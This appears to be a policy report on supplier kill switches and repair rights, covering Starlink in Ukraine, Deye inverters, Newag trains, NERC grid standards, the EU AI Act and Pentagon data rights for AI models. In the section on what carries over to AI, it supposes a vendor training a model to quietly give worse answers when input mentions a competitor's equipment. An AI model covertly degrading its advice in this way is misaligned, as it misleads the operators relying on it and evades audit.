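Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Troops used it to share video from drones and to direct artillery. Starlink is not an AI system, but its supplier can switch it off remotely while the customer holds the equipment. Accounts differ on what SpaceX did to the service that autumn.

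*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (Reuters, July 2025) reports that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian forces were advancing. People familiar with the order told Reuters that staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. An attempt to surround a Russian position at the town of Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine later retook the town.

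Reuters' sources linked the order to Musk's fear that Russia might retaliate with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error, and Musk had said months earlier that he would never turn Starlink off. It is unclear how long the outage lasted. Ronan Farrow's 2023 New Yorker article, *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule*, quotes a Ukrainian signals soldier on connections that failed during an advance. The soldier said commanders had to drive toward the fighting to get within radio range, which put them in danger.

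A second dispute concerns Crimea. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the coast as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the service extended to Crimea. Musk later added that US sanctions barred SpaceX from providing service there without government approval.

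According to the corrected account, Musk did not interrupt a working service, but in both accounts the drones stopped at a boundary that only the supplier could see and move. The Pentagon later bought some of this control. The New York Times reported in July 2023 that a contract for 400 to 500 new terminals let the department set where in Ukraine they would work.

In early 2026, Ukraine asked SpaceX to restrict the service because Russian forces had obtained terminals and were mounting some of them on attack drones. SpaceX first cut off terminals that moved too fast, then allowed only those on a Ukrainian register to work in the country. Russian units lost their connections, as did some Ukrainian soldiers whose privately bought terminals were not yet registered. SpaceX could not tell from a terminal's location which side its owner was on, so the accuracy of the shut-off depended on the list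 Ukraine supplied.

### When nothing milder will work

SpaceX's 2026 restrictions are also a strong argument for letting suppliers keep an off switch. The Russian units had no enforceable contract, and no Ukrainian court could have made them return the terminals. Destroying the terminals one at a time would have taken time and lives. The same reasoning applies when someone steals a customer's password and uses its account on a hosted model for an attack, because the vendor can end the attacker's access in minutes.

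The argument is also persuasive when the customer is responsible for the abuse and refuses to stop. Microsoft could not have filtered out the surveillance without examining files it had promised to keep private, and a lawsuit would have left its storage in use for months or years. A supplier that can only complain may have to keep assisting what it believes is a serious abuse.

Shutting off all service is harder to defend when the supplier can block the specific misuse or suspend the one account responsible. For flaws like the one Amazon found, Anthropic has proposed scoring how much new capability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. In the most severe cases, such as attackers using the technique to devastate a power grid, the company would begin countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.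 Amazon's technique would score low on new capability if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in low scores, so a government would want someone else to check them.

Even the company that was subject to the 2026 order accepts that a government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei had argued for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. This procedure would give military and infrastructure customers some idea of what could trigger a shut-off and how they might regain access, but in an emergency they might still have only hours to switch to an alternative.

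## Vendor access to power, rail and other infrastructure

Power companies, railways and water utilities often give suppliers standing remote access to their control systems, so that the suppliers' engineers can diagnose faults, tune equipment and install updates without travelling to the site. A supplier, or an attacker who breaks into the supplier's systems, may also be able to stop the equipment over the same connection.

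Suppose a gas turbine at a power station begins to vibrate. The station's staff may never have seen the fault, while the manufacturer's specialists have seen it in dozens of similar machines. If the specialists can log in remotely, they may find the cause and adjust the controller's settings within hours. Otherwise, the turbine could stand idle until one of them arrived.

### How a supplier's session works

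The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-7* (2020) explains how a supplier should connect to a utility's control systems. The utility first sets up a boundary around those systems, called an electronic security perimeter, and blocks all traffic across it except the kinds it has approved.

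The supplier's engineer can reach a machine inside this boundary only through an intermediate computer, called a jump host. The engineer logs in to the jump host over an encrypted link, using a password and a second proof of identity such as a one-time code. The engineer then operates the jump host remotely, and the jump host communicates with the turbine's controller. The engineer's laptop sends only the traffic needed to operate the jump host, so a virus on the laptop has far fewer ways to reach the turbine.

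The utility decides whether to allow the supplier remote access. A cautious utility keeps the supplier's account disabled except during agreed jobs, and has a technician watch each one. Either side can end a session, but the supplier cannot reopen one that the utility has blocked.

Some vendor connections run automatically. A turbine may continuously send readings to its manufacturer's servers, and software updates may arrive over the same connection. A hosted AI model would also depend on such a connection, so a utility that cuts off a supplier because of a suspected break-in would lose the model too, perhaps when its staff most need help.

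### Deye's solar inverters

Householders rarely have a security perimeter or a technician to watch what a supplier does. In November 2024, some owners in the United States found that their solar inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working and displayed an error message. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses.

According to installers in an online discussion, *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, the American company Sol-Ark has exclusive rights to sell Deye's hardware in the United States under its own brand. The inverters that failed carried Deye's brand and had entered the country through unofficial sellers. One installer had heard that many owners did not know this.

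In a statement to a German technology site, included in heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye denied controlling the devices remotely. It said that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all in the United States. According to Deye, the inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and a failed check triggers the message without any action by the company. Deye gave safety as the reason, saying that improper use could be dangerous. Its contracts forbid distributors to sell inverters in the United States without certification to UL safety standards.

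BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported that the shutdown was wider and that inverters with no internet connection kept working. If so, the check relied on something sent over the network, such as a server's reply or new software. Deye's denial could still be true if it means only that no employee sent a command to a particular house. But Deye built the check into the inverters, and somebody had to decide which inverters would pass.

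The safety explanation is also incomplete. Two competing suppliers, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), pointed out that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which protect a distributor's sales and are unrelated to electrical safety. Both companies had a commercial interest in raising this, but Deye's own explanation also depended partly on its distributor contracts.

Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and could not provide warranty service for the inverters, although the message suggested that it could. It offered the affected households discounted replacements until the end of the year. Some owners faced paying for a second inverter because of an agreement between companies with which they had no contract.

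An attacker could do far more damage through the same channel. The security company Bitdefender found flaws in the online platforms that Deye and another company, Solarman, use to manage solar equipment. According to Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second*, the plants involved had a capacity of 195 gigawatts, about 20% of the world's solar output. Switching off even a small part of that capacity at once could destabilize a grid.

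The US Federal Communications Commission has since added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk, according to SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*. To count as domestic, an inverter must be made in the United States, and at least 65% of its components, by cost, must be domestic. This test depends on where an inverter comes from, so the listing would not cover an American inverter with the same kind of authorization check.

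### Newag's trains

A similar dispute in Poland concerned who may repair a train. Woźniak recounts in *Newag admits* that Newag's Impuls passenger trains suffered suspicious breakdowns for years, often after another company had serviced them. One such company, the workshop SPS, brought in a group of security researchers called Dragon Sector to find out why its trains would not start.

The researchers copied the software from the trains' control computers and worked out what it did. At a hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2023, they described code that locked a train after it had stood for days at the coordinates of certain rival workshops. Other code reacted when someone replaced a component. They also found that pressing certain buttons in sequence in the driver's cab could unlock a train.

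Newag denies installing any such locks and has blamed interference by others. It sued SPS and Dragon Sector in the Warsaw District Court for defamation and copyright infringement, and estimated the damage to its reputation at €1.37 million, according to Railway Supply's *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (2024). The copyright case opened on August 28, 2024.

Woźniak reports that Newag admitted in that case that Dragon Sector had not modified the software in the trains' onboard controllers. The copyright claim can still succeed, because copying software can infringe copyright even if nobody changes it. The admission makes it hard to argue that the researchers planted the code they found, but it does not establish who wrote that code or why. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025), updated in May 2026, still describes the matter as a legal dispute over allegations, and the court does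 not appear to have given a final judgment.

### What carries over to an AI model

Both cases involved conditions in ordinary software rather than an AI model, but the software around a model can contain similar conditions. For example, a grid operator's forecasting system might stop when a contractor replaces one of its servers.

An expert could find such a condition by analyzing the program, as Dragon Sector did, but the Newag lawsuit shows that the expert might be sued. A vendor could instead train a model to give worse answers when its input mentions a competitor's equipment, and an auditor could easily miss this.

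Such a model would also attract less attention than a train that won't start. If its advice got slightly worse after a rival had serviced it, the operator might mistake the decline for an ordinary regression.

Like Deye's buyers, a utility that gets an AI model through an integrator is at the end of a long supply chain. A licensing dispute between the integrator and the model's developer could leave the utility without the model, even if it hasn't broken any agreement of its own.

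### Grid security standards in North America

NERC's standards apply most strictly to control systems whose failure would have a high or medium impact on the grid. A utility that lets vendors connect to such a system must have a way to see which vendor sessions are active and to disable them. NERC says the requirement covers automatic connections between machines as well as engineers logging in. It counts software developers, resellers and integrators as vendors if they have a contract with the utility or its affiliates.

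A utility must be able to cut a vendor's session, but it decides when to do so. NERC has similar rules for the firewalls and other systems that guard the perimeter. A utility that has cut a vendor off from one of these systems may let the vendor reconnect when critical operations require it, on conditions the utility sets.

The utility can also control vendor access at its network perimeter. NERC expects a utility to know which outside addresses its control systems need to reach, and to limit traffic to those. A hosted AI model could exchange data with those systems only after the utility approved the connection, and the utility could end the exchange by withdrawing its approval.

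A separate standard covers software changes. Barragan's *Supply Chain Considerations*, for the regional grid body Texas RE, explains that utilities must verify the identity of the source and the integrity of the software before installing it. This applies to operating systems, firmware, commercial and open-source software, and security patches. The standard also requires utilities to authorize and document these changes.

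According to NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity*, these checks are meant to ensure that software comes from a legitimate source and that nobody has altered it since. CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 would have passed, because it reached customers exactly as CrowdStrike had released it. A retrained model with a serious regression would pass too.

Barragan's list does not include model weights, though a utility could reasonably treat new weights as a new version of commercial software. Hosted models are a bigger gap, because when the vendor replaces one, the utility installs nothing and has no file to verify.

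Most control systems on the grid fall into the low-impact category, which has fewer rules. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards for the United States, strengthened those rules in *Order No. 918*. Utilities will have to authenticate remote users of these systems, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic in either direction. FERC was concerned that an attacker might use many small systems at once.

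Two members of the public objected that the new standard did not go far enough. One, Tammer Haddad, called it a "detection-only approach" that would let intruders remain in a network after someone had noticed them. FERC answered that utilities must already have plans for responding to incidents, and that NERC was working on better guidance. Haddad's objection matters most for small utilities, which may have nobody on duty at night to act on an alarm.

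A NERC review quoted by the American Public Power Association identifies low-impact systems, third-party operators and newly registered solar and other inverter-based plants as outside the stricter standards, and calls the gap "a security risk". Household inverters like Deye's are not part of the high-voltage grid, so none of these standards protects their owners. FERC has separately ordered NERC to strengthen its rules on supply chain risk within 18 months of the order's effective date.

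### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides control of an AI system by assigning duties to its provider and its deployer. The provider, which may be the vendor or an integrator, develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, such as a utility.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that decides when to lower the pressure in a gas main would probably qualify, but one that drafts shift reports probably would not. The list omits railways because the EU regulates them through separate product laws.

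| Situation | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The system is operating normally | Collect and analyze data on its performance | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs |
| The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers | None until the provider or an authority makes contact |
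| The deployer has reason to think that using the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Investigate the cause | Suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities |

Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply of it, while recalling one means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. The duty to disable a system does not give the provider access to it, so a vendor that supplied an offline copy would have to ask the utility to turn it off.

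Missing documentation can breach the Act without making a system dangerous. The provider may choose to correct such a fault while the system keeps running. A utility that lets its vendor disable a system remotely would benefit from a contract that specifies which faults justify disabling it.

The provider's duty to monitor performance also gives the provider a legal reason to keep receiving some information about a system after delivery. The amended Act keeps this duty, and the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. If the utility runs the model on a closed network, the provider will have to rely on what the utility chooses to send.

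Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways a customer can become a provider: selling or using another company's high-risk system under its own name, substantially modifying such a system, or putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. A provider can therefore have some later changes assessed in advance, much as American makers of medical devices can.

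Suppose a water company buys a general chatbot to answer questions about its manuals, then connects it to the pumps and lets it set the pressure. Because this new use is high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties, including correcting faults. The original provider must normally help by supplying information and technical access. Steptoe notes that this obligation does not apply if the provider had expressly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the provider's terms could therefore leave the water company responsible for a model it cannot repair.

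None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Duties for stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those in critical infrastructure, now begin on December 2, 2027. Duties for AI embedded in regulated products begin on August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the new dates apply to both providers and deployers.

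The delay was partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This could encourage utilities to put off a major update, even one that would make a system safer.

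The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. If an army's model mistakes a friendly unit for a target, the Act gives the army no right to a correction, recall or warning, so the army has to secure these by contract. The exclusion ends if someone uses the system for civilian purposes. Supplying a military base does not by itself exempt a power company from the Act.

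### AI in the control room

Grid operators already use machine learning to forecast demand and advise control-room staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision-support software that gives staff real-time "insights and recommendations". A bad update to such software first shows up as bad advice, which an experienced operator may reject. That protection weakens if staff have only seconds to decide or no longer have another source to check the advice against.

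The International Society of Automation (2025), an engineering body, has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control. It treats generative AI, including language models, separately from older kinds of machine learning. This distinction is also useful for updates, because engineers can usually test a model that forecasts one number much more thoroughly than one that answers any question in words.

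It is less clear who approves a new version of a model. The training company HSI points out in *AI in the Control Room* that NERC's standards "were not written with self-learning or frequently updating AI systems in mind". It advises utilities to ask who approves and certifies the models used in operations, and how updates are tracked. The standards already make the utility responsible for approving changes to software inside the perimeter, but in practice the vendor decides on changes to a hosted model unless the contract gives the utility a say.

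NERC told FERC that it would check its standards against new risks, including AI and cloud services, and opposed a separate study because it would duplicate that work. Buchanan presented the same aim to Texas utilities in July in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026). Eleven revised standards will take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). They make it easier for utilities to run several virtual computers on one machine but do not specify who approves an AI model.

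NERC is also considering a second, more flexible set of standards, known as the 100-series, for cloud services and systems that other companies run. In *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the proposal to affect utilities' vendor contracts as well as their audits. Such standards could make hosted AI easier to use in control rooms. Unless they also require vendors to announce new versions, a utility could comply fully without knowing which version of a model its staff are using.

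## Technical data rights and the right to repair weapons software

Utilities worry about suppliers having access to their equipment, but armed forces often have weapons that no supplier can access and that they may still be unable to repair. When the US Navy buys a ship, the companies that designed its engines and wrote its software normally keep ownership of the designs and code, and the contract licenses some of them to the government. Whether sailors can fix a fault, or hire another company to fix it, depends on the license terms and on what the companies have handed over.

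### Who may use, change and share the software

Under the Pentagon's procurement regulation, the DFARS, the government's rights in computer software and in technical data, such as drawings and manuals, depend mainly on who paid for development.

| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all of the development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose |
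| Government-purpose rights | The government and the company both paid | Use, change and share it for government purposes, including with rival contractors. After a set period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The company paid for everything | Use it inside the government, but not to manufacture the item. Sharing is possible only in narrow cases such as emergency repairs |
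| Restricted rights (software) | The company paid for everything | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it. Support contractors may correct faults under set conditions |
| Commercial license | The company also sells the software to the public | Whatever the company's usual license allows, unless the license conflicts with federal law or the two sides agree on other terms |

The two sides can also negotiate a special license outside these categories, but the Pentagon cannot accept less than limited rights in technical data, according to GAO.

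A license is of little use if the government never received the material it covers. For example, the Navy can have the full right to change a program but be unable to do so in practice because the contract did not require the company to deliver its source code.

### One component, three ways of paying

Suppose a company writes software that helps a ship's radar tell drones from birds. Two years after delivery, an enemy introduces a drone that the software misclassifies as a bird, and the Navy wants a rival company to fix the software.

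If the government paid for all of the software's development, the Navy has unlimited rights. It can give the source code to a rival company, pay for a new version and install it on every ship without the original company's consent.

If the company paid for all the development, the Navy has restricted rights. The Navy's own programmers may modify the software, and it may let a support contractor correct the fault if that contractor protects the code. It may not give the code to the rival to build a competing product. Such a company often delivers only a version that computers can run but programmers can't easily read, so even the Navy's own programmers can do little with it.

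If the Navy and the contractor both paid to develop the software, the Navy has government-purpose rights. It can invite bids to correct the code and show the code to bidders who agree to keep it confidential. For the first five years, the winner may not use the code in products for other customers.

If the company and the government both fund a single, inseparable program, the government gets government-purpose rights to all of it regardless of their shares, even if the company spent $9 million and the government $1 million. But if the government's $1 million paid for a separate module, such as the operator's display, the government gets unlimited rights to the display and only restricted rights to the code that recognizes drones. A contractor therefore has good reason to keep privately funded parts separate and to record who paid for what.

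Research that a contractor charges to its general overhead counts as private expense, even though the government helps cover that overhead through the contract prices it pays.

The company might also sell the same program to airports. The Navy would then normally get the airports' license, which might forbid any modification.

### The exception for maintenance data

Congress made an exception to the rule that the government's rights to technical data depend on who paid for development. The government has unlimited rights to data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, even if the company paid for all of the development. The exception doesn't cover "detailed manufacturing or process data", which describes how the company makes the item.

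For simple repairs, the line between maintenance information and process data is clear enough. Instructions for removing, testing and replacing a pump fall under the exception, while the machining steps for making a new pump do not. But a depot that restores a worn turbine blade may have to repeat the manufacturer's coating process, at the same temperatures and in the same order. The depot needs that information for maintenance, but it is also process data. The Pentagon's in-house intellectual property specialists told GAO that such overlaps are not uncommon. The statute does not say how to treat them, so program offices and contractors argue about them case by case.

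Software falls further outside the exception because the law's definition of technical data excludes it. The government can claim the manual for the radar program as maintenance data, but not the code.

### Five programs that depend on their suppliers

Between March 2024 and September 2025, GAO examined how these rules work for five weapons already in service: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armored vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. It read their contracts and plans and interviewed program officials and maintainers. GAO chose programs with known data problems, so its findings do not show how common those problems are elsewhere. A separate Pentagon survey covered more than 200 programs. Half of those that responded lacked data or rights, which made it harder to hold competitions or do their own repairs, and most said they could not overcome the barriers.

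All five programs in GAO's review had vendor lock. When a crane's hydraulic motor broke on a Littoral Combat Ship, the experienced ship-repair company the Navy had hired would not do the job without the motor's manufacturer present. The ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials called quick. The Army had tried and failed to get unlimited rights for the basic Stryker, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the vehicle's manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million.

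The government caused some of the trouble itself. None of the four programs that had written the required intellectual property strategy had included everything Pentagon policy calls for. Programs also struggled to check the data they received. One part of the Stryker program alone received at least 1,274 separate items. F/A-18 officials checked a 5% sample of each delivery and sent back the whole delivery if they found an error. They rejected 80% of deliveries because the contractor had marked the data with improper restrictions.

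A program that loses track of its data rights may pay for them twice. The Air Force built a software tool that scans old contracts for rights the service already owns, and it showed that the F-15 program had full rights to a part that was causing trouble. By February 2025, only the tool's developers could access it, because no single program wanted to pay for something that benefited all of them.

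Programs succeeded in getting technical data when they negotiated for it while the company still had a sale to win. For a new gun system on the Stryker, the Army rated bidders higher if they offered more data rights, and it got a complete set of designs. The F/A-18 program bought a full set with its last order of aircraft. The Navy may share some of that data freely, but for new parts and safety-critical items it must first offer the work to the original manufacturer. Officials across the Pentagon told GAO that few options remain once production ends.

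GAO recommended that the Pentagon publish advice for programs already in service, assess the software tools for checking data, and collect lessons from programs that have dealt with these problems. The Pentagon agreed with all three recommendations, but as of September 2026 it had completed none and had given GAO target dates between June and September 2027. Congress had not clarified the rule on manufacturing data either.

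### Who controls the F-35's software

The F-35 depends on its suppliers for code, data and parts. Lockheed Martin writes the software that flies the aircraft and runs its sensors, under contracts with the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office. Foreign buyers do not get the source code. In 2009 the American official who ran the program's international side told Reuters that this applied to every partner, including Britain, which had pressed hard for access.

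The F-35 also uses mission data files, which are separate from that software and describe the radars, missiles and aircraft that a pilot may meet in a particular region. The aircraft compares what its sensors detect with these descriptions. With an old file it can still fly and fire, but it may fail to recognize a new air-defense radar. Government laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare the American files. Several allies, including Britain and Australia, control the content of their own files but prepare them with American tools in a shared laboratory at the same base. Israel negotiated more control and fitted its own electronic warfare equipment to its F-35s.

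Squadrons also depend on a logistics system originally built by Lockheed Martin to plan maintenance and order parts. One F-35 official told GAO that the technical data the US government formally receives for the program is often out of date by the time anyone reviews it. The program pays for access to the contractor's computers to see the current version.

### Why fewer F-35s are ready to fly

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports a steep fall in readiness. The mission-capable rate is the share of time an aircraft can perform at least one of its missions, and the full mission-capable rate is the share of time it can perform all of them.

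| Across the US fleet | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | About 450 | More than 800 |
| Mission-capable rate | 67% | 44% |
| Full mission-capable rate | 38% | 25% |

Both rates fell by about a third. Multiplying the first rate by the size of the fleet gives about 300 usable aircraft at any given time in 2021 and about 350 in 2025. This is a rough estimate, since the rates cover only aircraft held by F-35 units, but it suggests that the services gained perhaps 50 usable aircraft while adding about 350 to the fleet.

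GAO does not say how much of the decline each cause accounts for, but most of its evidence concerns parts and repairs. In its own evaluation, the program office identified slow depot repairs and difficulty buying parts as root causes. The program had for years underestimated how many spares the fleet would need. A 2025 study by the main contractor found too little manufacturing capacity for 48 parts, including some, such as the cockpit canopy, that are among those that most often keep aircraft from flying.

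Air Force officials attributed the drop in fiscal 2025 partly to new aircraft that the program had accepted but that could not perform missions because their software was late. They also cited scarce parts and corrosion. The contractor had not finished the software, so a right to modify it would not have helped the Air Force much.

A lack of technical data did limit corrosion repair. Maintainers told GAO that without the data they need contractor support to repair much of the corrosion, and that there are too few contractors to keep up. In 2023 program officials said that many projects to let military staff do more of the work had never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with vendors took too long.

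The program's recovery plan also puts spare parts ahead of technical data. It calls for an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031, including $7.3 billion for spare parts and repair materials, and aims to raise the two rates to 80% and 65% by 2030. The plan addresses every major problem GAO identified in earlier reports except access to technical data. GAO lists that omission as a risk to the plan, though buying data would not by itself supply the missing canopies.

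### Allied fears of a "kill switch"

In March 2025, after the Trump administration suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, Europeans began asking whether Washington could disable the F-35s it had sold them. Portugal's defense minister, Nuno Melo, said the United States might limit the use or maintenance of aircraft Portugal was considering buying, or the supply of parts for them.

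The F-35 Joint Program Office replied that "there is no kill switch". Lockheed Martin said it gives customers all the systems and data they need to sustain the aircraft. Belgium's chief of defense, General Frederik Vansina, said there was no sign that anyone could disable the jet remotely, and the Swiss defense ministry gave a similar assurance. All of them had an interest in defending the aircraft, as its seller, maker or buyers, but nobody has produced evidence of a hidden switch.

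Melo's worry about maintenance and parts is harder to answer. F-35 users draw most of their spares from a shared global pool, and GAO notes that the US government owns the parts until they are installed on an aircraft. An ally that lost access to the pool could keep flying for a while by taking parts from some of its jets to repair others, but it would also stop receiving new software and help with mission data. Even with full American support, the US fleet has a mission-capable rate of 44%, so an ally without that support would probably see its own rate fall quickly.

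In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, said users could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, but did not explain how. Even if Dutch engineers could load their own software, they would still need canopies and engine parts.

### Repair bills in Congress

In 2025 both chambers of Congress passed drafts of the annual defense policy act, the NDAA, that included a military "right to repair." The measure would have required contractors to give the Pentagon the technical data it needs to make repairs itself instead of flying in the manufacturer's technicians. The White House supported it, but the final act for fiscal 2026 left it out. The two senators who had written it, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Tim Sheehy, accused Congress of siding with contractors, according to Fox News. The House Armed Services Committee responded that the act orders an audit of missing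 data rights. Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA* likewise describes the repair language as mostly removed.

Lawmakers revived the idea within months. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee added repair provisions to its fiscal 2027 defense policy bill and adopted the bill by 44 votes to 12, as reported in Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, said the provisions would close loopholes that stop troops from repairing their equipment. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, won an amendment to secure access to critical technical data without "contractor monopolies", in the words of Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

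The full House passed the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. A vote to bring the Senate's own bill to the floor failed, 50 to 46, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The two chambers can still negotiate a final act from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. On November 12 those talks were continuing, and defense industry groups were campaigning against the repair provisions, according to Newsroom America's *House Shelves Hegseth Impeachment as 'Right to Repair' Fight Looms Over NDAA* (2026). Given what happened in 2025, House passage is weak evidence that repair rights will survive.

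The effect of such a law depends heavily on the default it sets. If the government starts with government-purpose rights, it can hire a rival to do repairs unless the contractor negotiates narrower rights. At present, the government has to negotiate for broader rights in anything developed with private money. Changing the default would matter most in the many contracts where an overworked program office never negotiates the point. It would matter much less if the law exempted commercial products or did not require contractors to deliver the data.

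### Would repair rights get more weapons working?

Supporters argue that letting troops make their own repairs saves money and keeps them safer, since a unit under fire can't wait for a technician. POGO's *Right to Repair Saves Money, Strengthens National Security* made this case to the armed services committees. The second-highest officer of the Marine Corps wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). The crane on the Littoral Combat Ship illustrates the supporters' concern, because the Navy had to wait even though a capable repair company was at hand.

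Contractors reply that their designs are often the most valuable thing they own. A company that spends its own money on a better engine expects to earn some of it back from parts and repairs. If the government can pass the designs to a competitor, the company may raise its price, invest less or stay out of the market. Jovovic (2026) writes in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* that industry fears losing both revenue and control of its intellectual property, and that lawmakers have to balance this concern against the military's need for data. GAO's evidence partly supports the contractors, since the agency found that asking for more data than a program needs can raise costs or lead companies to refuse to bid.

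The F-35 also gives opponents a strong argument that money spent on data nobody uses would be better spent on spares. If aircraft sit idle for lack of canopies, a maintainer with perfect repair instructions still can't fix them.

But a lack of data rights can also cause a parts shortage. The F/A-18 maintainers took cables from grounded aircraft because only one company could make new ones. The F-35 program office lists slow depot repairs as a root cause, and these may be slow partly because the depot has to wait for the manufacturer. Data rights would help with such shortages only after another company had built up the capacity to do the work, and they would do little where every qualified factory is already full.

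The evidence favors a right aimed at repair, with access to manufacturing data when a repair requires it. The F/A-18 agreement shows that a contractor can accept something like this if it keeps first claim on the most sensitive work. Such a right is unlikely to restore the F-35's readiness by itself, and no one has measured how much it would save across the armed forces.

### What the same rights would give for an AI model

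Modifying an AI model takes more than source code, and the DFARS definitions fit some of the other things badly.

| What the customer needs | How the DFARS definitions treat it |
|---|---|
| Training code | Computer software |
| Weights | Unsettled: they resemble both software and a database |
| Training data | Probably a database, though other people may own much of the content |
| Test sets and results | The government has unlimited rights to test data if the contract specified the testing. The vendor's private test sets are a different matter |
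| Computing power | Outside the definitions. The customer has to buy or rent it |

The regulation defines a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform an operation. Its definition of software also includes source code, algorithms and related material that would let someone recreate the program, but excludes databases, which are collections of recorded data that a computer can process. These definitions predate large language models and do not mention model weights. Weights resemble instructions because they determine what a model does, but they look more like a database because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until a separate program loads it.

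The customer's rights could change considerably depending on whether model weights count as software. If they do, and the vendor paid for the training, the narrowest standard category is restricted rights, which would still let an army fine-tune the model and have a support contractor correct faults.

If weights are a database, they may count as technical data. The government could then argue that it needs them to operate the system, and claim unlimited rights under the exception for operation and maintenance. A vendor would answer that Congress meant the exception for manuals and repair instructions, or that the weights are a record of its manufacturing process. A court would probably hesitate to hand over an AI company's most valuable asset on that basis, but the exception's wording allows the government's argument.

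Most military customers may never have this dispute, because they buy models that the vendor also sells to the public. The vendor's license then applies, and it may forbid fine-tuning. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were also "other transactions" for prototypes. The standard clauses on data rights do not automatically apply to such agreements, so the two sides can agree on almost any terms.

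Funding is harder to separate in military versions of commercial models. Suppose a vendor spends $500 million of its own on a model, and the Pentagon pays $5 million to fine-tune it for intelligence summaries. If the fine-tuning changes the original weights, both sides have paid for a single file. By the logic of the radar example, the government could claim government-purpose rights to the whole file and give it to a rival company. The vendor would say that the fine-tuning was only a minor modification, and the regulation still treats a commercial product with minor modifications as commercial.

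The vendor could avoid the argument by fine-tuning in a way that leaves the original weights as they are and stores the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. The government might then have unlimited rights to the adapter, which is useless without the model it adapts.

A customer can make a useful repair with only some of the items in the table. Fine-tuning requires the weights, and the vendor's test sets would help check for regressions. The training code and original data are useful mainly for rebuilding the model from scratch, which few armed forces could afford. A law that gave the military source code but not weights would therefore leave out the most useful item.

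These rights don't help with a hosted model unless the contract also requires the vendor to deliver a copy. The Stryker program got its designs by scoring bidders on the rights they offered. An army choosing between AI vendors could likewise give bidders credit for delivering the model's weights, permitting fine-tuning and providing a usable test set. It would have to ask for these before choosing a winner, while several vendors were still competing.

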